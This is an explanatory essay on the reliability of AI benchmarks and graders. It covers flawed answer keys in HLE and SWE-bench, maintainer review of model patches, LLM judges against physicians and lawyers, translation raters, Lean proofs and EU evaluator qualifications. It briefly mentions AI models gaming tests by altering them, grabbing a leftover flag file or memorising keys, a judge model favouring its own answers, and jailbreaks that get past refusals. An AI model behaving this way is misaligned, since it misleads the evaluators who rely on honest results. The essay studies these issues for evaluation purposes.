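HLE's selection process made matters worse, as Ríos also suggests. Contributors could submit a question only if leading models failed it, and they competed for prizes of up to $5,000 a question. Of some 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 passed this filter. Suppose that 3% of the attempts had a wrong answer key. Models would be marked wrong on nearly all of those 2,100, even if their answers were correct, so wrong keys would make up about 16% of the 13,000 that passed. This is only an illustration, since some attempts may have been retries of the same question. Reviewers then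 cut the 13,000 to about 6,000 candidates and finally to 2,500, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version of the HLE paper published in *Nature*. If the reviewers weren't checking the answers, this cut would not have removed many of the wrong ones.

Phan and colleagues had run two audits of their own before releasing the test. Reviewers from leading American universities examined 300 questions, and the team removed or revised others with similar faults. Reviewers then examined a fresh sample of 300. Question writers could defend any disputed questions, and the final estimate was that experts disagreed with the answer key on 15.4% of questions. With a sample of 300, that figure could be off by about four points either way.

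After FutureHouse's criticism, Phan and colleagues arranged another review of questions in biology, chemistry and health, which found that about 18% were disputed. The figure would have been 25%, close to FutureHouse's result, if one dissenting reviewer had been enough to count a question as disputed. Phan and colleagues argue that one reviewer is too few, because in several cases someone knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that settled the matter and that the others had missed. They add that some questions draw on contributors' own experiments, which a literature search cannot confirm.

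The first argument is persuasive, and it applies to any panel that plans to hire one specialist per subject. The second is less reassuring, because if only the person who ran the experiment can vouch for an answer, nobody relying on a certificate could confirm it, even though the answer key may well be right. A disagreement rate of 18% is still high for a test meant to have unambiguous answers.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported a later, larger check in *HLE-Verified*. They reviewed all 2,500 questions using outside experts, repeated attempts by several models, and a final decision by in-house experts. They passed 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The faults they looked for included missing assumptions and errors of notation, so a repaired question did not necessarily have a wrong answer. For the repairs, two expert teams worked separately on each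 question before a third group chose or combined their versions.

Zhai and colleagues tested eight models on questions that originally had a faulty problem or answer. The models scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher after the repairs, so errors in the test had caused many of the recorded failures. The team works for Alibaba, which develops its own models, but it published the revised questions so others could check them. It also recorded what kind of specialist could resolve each uncertain question.

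### Tests that engineers had already checked

Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed", even though its curators had 93 software developers check the tasks. The benchmark consists of 500 tasks from 12 open-source software projects. In each task, the model receives a project's code and a description of a fault, and an automatic grader runs software tests on its repair. Three of the developers reviewed each task to check that the description was clear and the tests were appropriate. Epoch AI had earlier put the remaining error rate at 5% to 10%.

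In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, before counting any flaws in the tasks OpenAI did not audit. Some of the problems were also in leading models' training data, which no reviewer could have detected by reading the tasks.

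OpenAI then recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. Some tests require details that the instructions never mention. Other tasks have instructions that omit a requirement or mislead the model, or tests that check so little that an incomplete fix passes.

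Both benchmarks took their tasks from the records of real software projects. A developer who changes a program writes tests for that particular change, often after a long discussion with colleagues that the task description leaves out. The tests may therefore require the function name the developer happened to choose, and a model that picks another name fails. A reviewer who compares the description with the accepted repair may miss this flaw, because the accepted repair passes. The flaw shows when someone solves the problem differently. This is probably why later auditors, who could study many attempts by capable models, found so much that the 93 developers had missed.

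Broken tasks do not only produce false fails. In eight months, the pass rate of leading models on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken and models fail only about 20%, they must be passing at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests would explain some of these passes. A model might also guess an unstated requirement from the surrounding code, or remember the original repair from its training data. Gema and colleagues saw something similar in MMLU, where models scored as well or better on the faulty law and logic questions as on the sound ones. They took this as possible evidence that the models had memorised the key, errors included. (Whether a project's maintainers would accept a repair that passes sound tests is a separate question.)

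Mathematics has had the same trouble, although its answers are about as objective as any. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected edition of FrontierMath, its collection of very difficult problems. The update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch's page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

### How far AI can check the key

In 2024, Gema and colleagues found it difficult to get language models to identify the errors in MMLU, even after giving them examples of each type of error. Two years later, OpenAI had AI agents that could run a task's tests, read the project's code and study why earlier attempts had failed. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 SWE-bench Pro tasks. The agents investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher who read their summaries judged 200 to be broken. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed every flagged task, forming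 their own opinion before they saw the automated analysis, and their review found 249 broken tasks.

The engineers and the agents found broadly the same kinds of fault, but the engineers found more. They most often disagreed about tests that check too little, which the engineers identified in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in 4.1%. For a performance claim, this is the worst fault to miss because it lets bad work pass. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged, so the number of broken tasks could be higher.

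Models can already help decide which questions a specialist should check. Zhai and colleagues found a strong association between models' confidence in their answers and whether the question or key contained an error. A panel with one week of a chemist's time could begin with the questions on which several confident models contradict the key. Letting the models change the key themselves would be risky, because they may share a mistake that the new key would then count as correct. Zhai and colleagues used the models' answers as evidence but left the decisions to experts.

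### Drawing out the model's best work

A panel with sound tasks and a correct answer key can still underestimate a model if nobody on it knows which tools to connect, how long to let the model work, or how to phrase the instructions. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the software around the models in its SWE-bench Verified runs, the test environments, and the limits on how much text a model could process, and scores rose significantly. Epoch AI also instructs models not to alter the tests, because a model that sensibly reorganises the code might otherwise fail for renaming something.

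A biologist may not know how to draw out a model's best work. If the model gives her a poor plan for an experiment, she can say exactly what is wrong with it, but she may conclude that the model can't do better when it only needed access to the right papers. An engineer can try twenty set-ups in an afternoon, but if he can't tell a workable plan from one that only sounds plausible, he doesn't know which set-up to keep or when to stop.

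The Frontier Model Forum advises teams to distinguish easily fixed problems, such as a bad prompt or a broken tool, from limits that a determined adversary might sometimes overcome and from real limits of the model. Telling these apart generally takes both a subject specialist, such as a biologist, and an engineer. The biologist reads the output and says what is missing, the engineer changes the set-up, and the biologist reads the next attempt. If the same gap remains after many changes, that is some evidence of a real limit.

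Safety training makes it harder to find a model's best performance because the model may refuse a request it could fulfil. Developers therefore keep less restricted versions for testing, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Even attackers with modest resources can often get past refusals with jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training) or a little further training.

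Evaluators could always try harder to draw out a model's best work, so a panel needs a rule for how much elicitation is enough. Appendix 3.2 of the safety and security chapter in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets one. Companies that sign the code commit to elicitation that at least matches what the relevant misusers could achieve. It must also match the context in which the companies expect people to use the model, including its tools and surrounding software.

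To test for misuse, the panel has to know what resources and skills adversaries would have. A novice may have only free tools and the jailbreaks that circulate online, whereas a well-funded group could retrain a stolen or published model. Someone who studies such groups can judge better than an engineer which techniques they would use, but an engineer has to reproduce those techniques.

Testing a model for ordinary use can mean giving it less help. Suppose a nephrologist tests a chatbot by typing in a patient's urine output, heart condition and dialysis schedule and asking for a fluid limit. She may get an excellent answer, but most patients would not think to mention those details, and her test would not show whether the chatbot asks for them. Her skill at prompting would lead the test to overstate how well the chatbot works for patients, though the same prompting would be appropriate if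 the intended users were nephrologists.

Even a test that matches what misusers can do with a model at release becomes outdated as people find better prompts and tools, often quickly. The Frontier Model Forum therefore suggests leaving a margin for improvement or treating results as valid for a limited time. It also warns that testing models one at a time can miss what they can do together. If one model is good at generating ideas and another at carrying them out, an attacker with access to both might get past a bottleneck that would stop someone using either model alone.

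## Grading specialised work without specialists

Specialists are slow and expensive graders, so evaluation teams usually start with software tests, a language model acting as judge, or paid online workers who can read the output but don't work in the field. To find out how many mistakes these graders make, researchers have specialists mark the same outputs and compare the verdicts. The error rate varies a lot with the kind of work.

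### Code that passes its tests

Large software projects have maintainers, the developers who decide which changes become part of the program. In March 2026, METR published a study in which four maintainers reviewed AI-written code for SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair benchmark described earlier. Two maintain scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The others maintain Sphinx, which produces documentation, and pytest, which developers use to test code. They reviewed 296 patches (proposed changes to a program) from five models, covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

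The maintainers worked on GitHub, where they normally review code. They accepted each patch or asked for changes, and gave a reason for each rejection. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written a patch, although it concedes that they might have guessed from the style. With few exceptions, the only AI patches they saw had passed the benchmark's tests, and METR counted the rest as rejected.

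Maintainers can be inconsistent or fussy, so METR mixed in 47 of the human patches that the projects had originally accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 34 ÷ 68 = 50%. The test scores needed no adjustment because every human patch passed the tests.

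After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24.2 percentage points higher on the tests than with the maintainers, compared with 34.9 points before it. These figures imply that about 58% of the models' patches passed the tests and that the maintainers would have accepted about 23%.

The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. The 68% comes from only 47 human patches, so it could be off by about 13 points either way, which would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject everything the tests rejected. It checked this on 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found valid patches for only one task. But those patches were not a random sample, and one in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%. OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found many tasks with tests that reject correct work, so the true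 rate may well be higher than one in 27. Even at 19%, the adjusted gap would be about 12 points.

Some patches were clearly false passes because they did not fix the reported problem, or fixed it but broke something else. Maintainers rejected others for code quality problems, such as long-winded code or ignoring the project's conventions. Because the whole gap between test scores and maintainers' decisions might seem to be a matter of taste, METR also counted the patches that maintainers rated as more than 80% of the way to acceptable. About 85% of the human patches reached roughly that level. The models again scored about half as high as they had on the tests.

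The kinds of failure changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed the tests without working properly. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on many tasks where earlier models had failed them, but with poor code, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's gains were mostly in code quality. METR also estimated time horizons, the task lengths at which a model succeeds half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes when graded by the tests and about eight minutes when graded by the maintainers, although the benchmark's tasks vary too little in length for precise estimates.

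METR does not claim to have found a fixed limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt at each task, whereas a human contributor would read the maintainer's comments and try again. Better prompts might also remove many of the complaints about quality. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, and later ones may do better.

The gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer, so the data can't separate the project's standards from the reviewer's. No outside programmers reviewed the same patches. The study is good evidence that the tests were too lenient, but a competent engineer who had never worked on pytest might have caught many of the same faults.

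### Language models as judges

Nobody can write a software test for medical advice, so teams grading thousands of answers often use an LLM judge. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) compared three such judges with 149 practising American physicians. Physicians had typed the 620 questions into OpenEvidence, a clinical question-answering tool, during one week in June 2026. A model reworded them slightly to remove identifying details.

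Each physician saw questions from their own specialty, with answers from two of four systems: OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They compared the two answers for accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness, without knowing which system had written which. They preferred OpenEvidence on all five criteria. On accuracy, its win rate was 24.7 percentage points higher than its loss rate. GPT-5.5's win rate was 21.1 points lower than its loss rate, and the other two systems won about as often as they lost.

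Feng and colleagues then had the three general-purpose models judge the same pairs. The models generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best, but not about how to rank the others. Feng and colleagues measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which compares the order of each pair of systems. Four systems make six pairs, so tau is (C − D)/6, where C is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and D is the number they put in opposite orders. Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones, and 0 when the rankings agree on half the pairs.

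Averaged over the five criteria, tau was 0.467 for Gemini, 0.267 for Claude, −0.200 for GPT-5.5 and −0.067 for a panel that combined the judges. There are 30 pairs across the five criteria. Ignoring ties, Gemini put 22 of them in the same order as the physicians, Claude 19, GPT-5.5 12 and the panel 14, compared with about 15 expected by chance.

These numbers also qualify the finding that the judges agreed about the winner. A judge that picks the same winner as the physicians gets at least three of the six pairs right, so its tau can't be below zero. GPT-5.5 and the panel must therefore have disagreed with the physicians about the best system on at least one criterion. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, particularly on accuracy and usefulness, although the physicians had ranked them last. Combining the judges did not cancel out this kind of error, and the panel did worse than two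 of its three members.

Four systems are very few to rank, since swapping two neighbours changes tau by a third. On accuracy, the physicians' scores for Claude and Gemini were only 0.6 points apart, well within the margin of error, so a judge that reversed them may not have been wrong. The judges also had no rubric and little computing time to reason, and better-prepared judges might have done better. Still, a hospital that used one of these judges to decide whether its second-choice tool was nearly as good as its first would be taking a considerable risk. (The comparisons only rank the systems, so even the physicians' verdicts do not show that the winner's answers were safe.)

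OpenEvidence, whose tool won, supplied the study's questions, helped plan the data collection, emailed 12,000 physicians, ran the survey and paid the participants. About half of the 149 participants had OpenEvidence accounts, and the tool's lead on accuracy was 33.8 points among account holders and 22.6 among the rest. None of the researchers is affiliated with the company, and the statistician analysed the results without knowing which system was which. Feng and colleagues also cite a study with the opposite result, in which 12 physicians at one institution rated general-purpose models above specialised tools, including OpenEvidence.

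OpenEvidence's involvement matters less for the comparison between judges and physicians, because both graded the same pairs. But every physician graded questions in their own specialty, so the study doesn't show whether a cardiologist grades heart questions better than a dermatologist.

*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024) included lay people as well as specialists. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists each read 25 questions from their own field and chose between answers from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4, acting as judge, agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60%, when chance would give 50%. The dietitians agreed with one another 75% of the time and the psychologists 72%, so these rates are a fairer target for GPT-4 than 100%. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement by four points in each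 field, or one question in 25.

When members of the public made the same choices, GPT-4 agreed with them 80% of the time. The researchers suggest this is because AI companies tune their models on lay people's preferences. Whatever the reason, generalists who check an LLM judge against their own verdicts may find close agreement and conclude that the judge is reliable, even when a dietitian would disagree with both.

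Law is a more extreme case. Poland's National Appeal Chamber settles disputes over public contracts, and lawyers must take an exam to join it. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave three models the 2025 exam under the human candidates' time limits. In the multiple-choice part, which a program could mark, GPT-4.1 got 74% right and Bielik, a much smaller Polish model, got 70%. Claude 4 Sonnet answered only 30 of the 50 questions in time. The other part required a written judgment on a case, and the pass mark was 50 points out of 100.

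The exam committee gave GPT-4.1's judgment 37 points, Claude's 30 and Bielik's 8, and found errors serious enough to disqualify all three. Karp and colleagues then gave the same judgments to GPT-4o, along with marking criteria drawn from the committee's documents and a correct legal analysis of the case. GPT-4o awarded 88, 90 and 85 points, passing all three. Its scores differed by at most five points, compared with 29 for the committee's. The two sets of marks were fairly close on language and style, so nearly all of the difference came from the marks for law and reasoning.

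This was one case, three judgments and a judge model that is now old, so the result is weak evidence of how often a current model would make the same mistake. But GPT-4o had more help than many LLM judges get, and its marks would have led to the wrong decision every time.

More recent models have been less easily misled, at least when reviewing AI research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about controlling the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when the data in a table has shifted from what a model expects. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each paper. Researchers who had written the original papers graded the results as they would a submission to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.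 They gave one a 2 out of 6, a "reject", and the other a 1, a "strong reject".

The agents also sent drafts to three automated reviewing tools and to a separate AI reviewer that saw only the finished document. One tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts. The other reviewers were much more negative, and the separate AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. Both agents gave the favourable reviews too much weight.

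The negative reviews contained many of the criticisms that the authors later made. This isn't enough to show that an LLM judge could have replaced the authors, because both papers were bad, as Kirgis and colleagues point out, and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. Testing whether these reviewers can recognise good research would require giving them good papers. The authors' grades have weaknesses too, since they knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues did get similar results when they repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol.

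### Readers who don't practise the trade

Machine translation researchers had a similar argument years earlier about human graders. In 2018, a team claimed that its system translated Chinese news into English as well as people did, based on ratings by bilingual crowd workers (people hired online for short tasks). *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) questioned whether such raters would notice subtle differences. It cites an 11-language project in which crowd workers rated machine translations higher than professional translators did, and corrected very little when asked to edit them.

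Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, tested this on a large scale using entries from WMT, an annual translation contest. They took ten sets of translations from English into German and ten from Chinese into English, including human translations. Six professional translators for each direction marked the errors in every passage and rated each one as major or minor. Their ratings produced a ranking to compare with the contest's own.

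For German, where a mix of researchers and translators had rated the contest entries, the contest's ranking correlated only weakly with the professionals'. For Chinese, where crowd workers had rated the entries, the correlation was negative. The crowd workers' ratings put one human translation last of nine, while the professionals ranked it above every machine translation.

But the crowd workers had also had a harder job, because they had compared the machine's English with a reference translation, without using the Chinese original. Freitag and colleagues therefore had new crowd workers rate the same translations from 0 to 6 with the original text beside them. Ten translations make 45 pairs, and in the published rankings for German, these crowd workers put 41 of the pairs in the same order as the professionals' error scores. For Chinese, they did so for only 27, when chance would give about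 22.

Crowd workers without professional training ranked German translations nearly as well as specialists did, but with the same instructions they ranked Chinese translations little better than chance. Chinese was harder for everyone, and the specialists' own marks also varied more on it. Testing the crowd workers only on German would not have shown how poorly they would do on Chinese.

Generalists can also be too harsh. One of the German entries was a human translation that linguists had reworded as much as they could, changing sentence structures and using many synonyms. The contest's raters ranked it last of ten, but the professionals ranked it third, above every machine. Freitag and colleagues think that less expert raters prefer literal translations because they are easier to check. Similarly, a grader may wrongly fail an unusual answer when comparing it with a familiar one.

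They also found that many automatic metrics (programs that score translations) matched the professionals' ranking better than the contest's human raters did. An evaluation team that can't afford specialists therefore shouldn't assume that an untrained person is the best substitute.

### Work that a machine can mark

A program can grade some tasks better than any person, even a specialist. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the flag is usually a long string of characters that nobody could guess. An agent that reports the right string has found the flag, and a security expert could add nothing to that verdict by reviewing its work. The same is true of a calculation with a single numerical answer, once someone has checked the answer key.

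A program can also grade enough answers to support strong claims. Certifying a failure rate below one in a thousand takes 3,000 answers, which a specialist would need weeks to judge, but a program could compare 3,000 numbers with a key in under a second. It would apply the same standard to every answer, which people find difficult. In METR's study, for example, maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had accepted. Anyone who disputes the result can run the program again.

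Some quite sophisticated work can be graded by a program. Kirgis and colleagues list several projects in which AI agents improve machine-learning systems and a program measures the improvement. In one, agents searched for faster ways to train a small language model and beat the human baseline. Training speed and the quality of the finished model showed whether their ideas worked, so nobody had to judge the ideas themselves. A specialist who judged them on paper might well have rejected some that worked.

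The tests in SWE-bench Verified are also automatic, but they misled people in a way that flags do not. Finding the flag is the task itself, whereas passing the tests is only a proxy for what the user wants, which is a repair that the project can keep. The tests would be a perfect grader if the claim were only that a model can make them pass. A panel therefore does not need specialists for marking when the program checks exactly what the certificate claims. Kirgis and colleagues make the corresponding point about research, that automatic checking is objective, repeatable and cheap but limits an evaluation to tasks whose success can be reduced to a measure chosen in advance.

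Automatic grading still needs supervision. In a hacking test, an agent might find the flag in a file that the organisers forgot to delete, and the grader would record a break-in that never happened. Someone reading the agent's logs would see this, and a generalist who knows how AI agents cheat may be better at spotting it than a specialist in the field under test.

### Checking a proof and checking what it proves

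Mathematics has the most rigorous automatic graders. A mathematician or a model writes a theorem and its proof in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, and a computer checks every step. According to Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026), the aim is to check whether the conclusion follows from the premises and the rules. If Lean accepts a proof, nobody has to read the argument to know that it is valid.

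On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems and form 372 families of related results. Human referees would need a very long time to read them all. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version soon after the release.

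OpenAI warned that results without a Lean version might contain mistakes. A day after the release, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others to correct arguments or clarify conditions. Lean would normally catch a sign error in the steps of a formal proof, because the next step would no longer follow.

Lean can't check whether the formal statement matches the intended theorem. The twin prime conjecture, which went unproved for well over a century after it was posed, says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly two, like 11 and 13. Suppose someone writes the formal statement as "for every number n, there are primes p and q, both greater than n, that differ by at most two", forgetting to require that p and q be different. This version is easy to prove, because p and q can be the same prime and Euclid showed that there is always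 a prime greater than n. Lean would rightly accept the proof, and someone careless could wrongly announce that a model had proved the twin prime conjecture.

A careful reader with school mathematics could catch that mistake. OpenAI's release also includes a proof of the Hodge conjecture for CM abelian varieties, a class of geometric objects. Terms like these rest on many layers of definitions, and an error in any one could change what a formal statement means. Only a specialist in that area could confidently say that the statement and its definitions match the conjecture.

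Even so, Lean saves specialists a great deal of work. Instead of checking every line of an argument that may run to a hundred pages, they can concentrate on the statement and the definitions behind it, which are usually much shorter. Techno-Science adds that a formal proof doesn't establish whether a result is new or important, which is the judgement that went wrong with the Erdős problems.

### Where generalists fail

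Errors in fluent prose are the most obvious hazard. The Polish examiners admitted that the models' judgments looked legally valid at first, and they changed their minds only after reading more closely. Good prose can mislead specialists too, but they know what to check next. GPT-4o's comments on the same judgments were mostly superficial.

Length may have a similar effect on specialists. In the study by Feng and colleagues, physicians rated GPT-5.5's accuracy far below its rivals' when its answer was the shorter of the two, but about equal when it was the longer. The longer answers may have been more accurate, or they may only have looked more thorough. Polish is most likely to mislead a grader who has nothing to check an answer against. A generalist who has the correct number can reject a wrong one, however well it is explained.

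Omissions are harder for a generalist to catch than errors, because there is no doubtful sentence to look up. The fluid schedule in the kidney study, for example, included no question about urine output. Similarly, one of the psychologists in the 2024 experiment complained that advice for parents described some activities but did not refer them to a professional. Excessive detail can be just as hard to spot. GPT-4 tended to treat a more detailed answer as a clearer one, whereas another psychologist preferred a short list of symptoms because a longer one might worry a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder.

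Generalists also struggle when practitioners share an unwritten standard. A software project may have a style guide, but contributors learn much of what its maintainers want by having their patches sent back. In the AI research experiment, the automated reviews included many of the faults that the authors considered fatal, such as hand-picked examples and sweeping conclusions from a few tests. But the reviews also listed numerous minor complaints, and the agents treated them all as about equally serious. A reviewer in the field knows which faults are fatal, and that knowledge is a large part of what they contribute.

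A written standard helps only if the grader can apply it. One criterion in the Polish exam, worth 30 points, was whether a judgment used the laws that applied to the case. The committee gave all three models zero on it. GPT-4o had the criterion and the correct legal analysis, but gave each of them 28. A newer model might grade much better, but the panel would need marks from people like the committee to find out.

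## Choosing specialists and checking them against each other

A panel that wants marks from specialists like those on the Polish exam committee must first decide who qualifies. It must also compare its specialists' marks, because two people with the same training may mark the same output differently.

### What counts as qualified

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out qualifications for people who test the most advanced models. Its safety and security chapter names four large-scale risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, provides an online copy of the English text, titled *Safety & Security Chapter*.

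Under Appendix 3.4, companies that sign the Code commit to evaluation teams that combine technical expertise with "relevant domain knowledge of the systemic risk". The appendix lists three "indicative" qualifications, any one of which is enough. The first is a PhD, recognised peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience relevant to the risk. The second is having designed a published evaluation method for that risk that is peer-reviewed or widely used. The third is three years' work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is too new for that.

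The list covers technical expertise as well as domain knowledge, so an engineer who designed a widely used virology test could qualify without having worked in a laboratory. She would be a generalist in the sense used here, and a team of only such engineers would lack the domain knowledge the appendix requires. Companies must also give their teams enough time, and the appendix suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. None of this applies to the lighter, often automated tests that companies run while developing a model.

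Appendix 3.5 adds independent outside evaluators, who must have "significant domain expertise", skill and experience in testing models, and sound information security. They must also agree to protect commercial secrets. A company can do without them if its model is similar to one already judged safe, or if it searches early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified. In that case it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable. The appendix has no rule for how much extra uncertainty to assume, so a company could proceed based only on its own team's judgment.

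*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) describes the Code as "a voluntary tool" for complying with the EU's AI Act. Companies that don't sign have to show in some other way that they comply.

Some companies objected to the qualifications while the Code was still a draft. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* argues that requirements such as a PhD favour one type of assessor without evidence that such people do the job better. It also argues that no single profile fits everyone, since in large companies researchers may design a test while security engineers run it. It recommends keeping the criteria optional until there are verifiable standards for assessors. Microsoft's German subsidiary sent the document to Germany's economics ministry on 8 April 2025, according to Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften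 für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025), an entry in Germany's public lobbying register. Microsoft, which later signed the Code, develops AI models and would have had to meet the requirements itself.

Disruptive Competition Project's *How to Finalise the GPAI Code* made a related complaint about the same draft, warning that its "highly prescriptive measures" for evaluation teams would put signatories at a disadvantage. A think tank called interface wanted outside assessment to be the default, with an exemption only if a four-week search found no qualified assessor. It argued that a requirement would encourage new evaluation organisations to enter the market. The final text is close to this position, since its 20 business days are equal to four weeks.

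Microsoft's objection about the evidence was reasonable. The grading studies described earlier suggest that knowledge of the field matters, but none shows that a PhD is a good sign of that knowledge, and reviewers with graduate degrees let many wrong answers into Humanity's Last Exam. The final Code partly addresses the objection by accepting work experience in place of a doctorate.

A panel can also test candidates directly by giving each one outputs with known faults and counting how many they catch. The test has to be fairly long for the result to be reliable, because a candidate who catches 18 of 20 faults could still, at 95% confidence, miss nearly a third of faults in the long run.

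### How close the specialism must be

A nephrologist may work mostly on transplants and seldom see a dialysis patient. According to Feng and colleagues, studies of medical AI often ignore such differences and have a few physicians rate questions from many fields. Their own study avoided this, but it had no comparison group of graders rating questions outside their areas.

Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, tried two levels of expertise when checking a benchmark for AI systems that search the scientific literature and write long reports with citations. An LLM judge scores each report on whether it covers the necessary points, stays relevant, and cites sources that support its claims. Hwang and colleagues hired five graders through Upwork, a freelancing website, at an average of $31 an hour. Four had PhDs and one a master's degree. Four were computer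 scientists, and the other was a mathematician who had graded computer science before.

In the "near-expert" condition, the four computer scientists sorted the benchmark's questions into those within, near and outside their expertise. Each then graded reports on five questions that were within or near it. In the "deep-expert" condition, each of the five graders wrote five new questions on subjects they knew intimately, ideally from their own research, and graded the reports answering them. Each question had three reports, which made 60 pairs to compare in the first condition and 75 in the second.

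The LLM judge's overall preferences matched the near-experts' on 65.0% of pairs and the deep experts' on 57.3%. On whether each report stayed relevant, agreement was higher with the deep experts (54.7%) than with the near-experts (43.3%). Hwang and colleagues conclude that a language model can estimate how a general researcher in the field would judge a report, but can't yet reproduce the judgement of someone who knows the exact topic.

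There are too few pairs to support this firmly, since the 7.7-point gap in overall preferences could be off by about 16 points either way. The conditions also used different questions and slightly different sets of AI systems. Because Hwang and colleagues measured agreement with a model, the results don't show which group of experts judged the reports better. Each question had only one grader in these conditions, so we also don't know whether deep experts agree with one another more than near-experts do.

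In a follow-up, Hwang and colleagues went back to cases where the LLM judge had disagreed with an expert about relevance, and showed the expert the model's reasons. The expert could keep their own answer, switch to the model's, or call the difference subjective and accept the model's answer as a defensible alternative. Deep experts and near-experts kept their own answers about equally often, 15% to 17% of the time, but near-experts switched to the model's answer more often, while deep experts tended to call the difference subjective. This may mean that people are easier to persuade at the edge of their subject. It is a reason to have graders record a verdict before they see a machine's, as OpenAI's engineers did when they reviewed SWE-bench Pro.

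Hwang and colleagues recommend choosing the depth of expertise to suit the purpose. A panel checking whether a chatbot gives sound advice on fluids during dialysis needs someone who treats dialysis patients. A family doctor is the better judge of whether family doctors can use the chatbot's summaries, because a dialysis specialist may object to missing details that family doctors don't need.

### Agreement beyond chance

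Suppose two nephrologists rate the same 200 chatbot answers as safe or unsafe. Each rates 160 (80%) as safe, and they agree on 150 of the 200 (75%).

| | Second passes | Second fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First passes | 135 | 25 | 160 |
| First fails | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

Agreement of 75% sounds respectable, but two people who each passed 80% of the answers at random would agree nearly as often. They would both pass 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the answers and both fail 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they would agree on 68%. Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement and divides by the most that the graders could have achieved beyond it:

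κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ = (0.75 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.07 / 0.32 ≈ 0.22

Kappa is 1 when two graders always agree, 0 when they agree as often as chance would predict, and negative when they agree less often than that. A kappa of 0.22 should worry a panel because, as the table shows, both nephrologists failed only 15 of the 65 answers that at least one of them failed. If the panel had hired only one of them, its list of unsafe answers would have depended heavily on which one it hired.

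If each nephrologist had instead passed half of the answers, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 75% raw agreement would have given a kappa of 0.50. Raw agreement therefore can't be compared between tests with different pass rates.

The physicians in Feng and colleagues' study agreed with one another between 74.1% and 76.9% of the time, depending on the criterion. They chose from five options, running from "A much better" to "B much better", so Feng and colleagues used a weighted kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The penalty grows with the square of the distance between two ratings, so ratings at opposite ends of the scale, four steps apart, incur 16 times the penalty of ratings one step apart.

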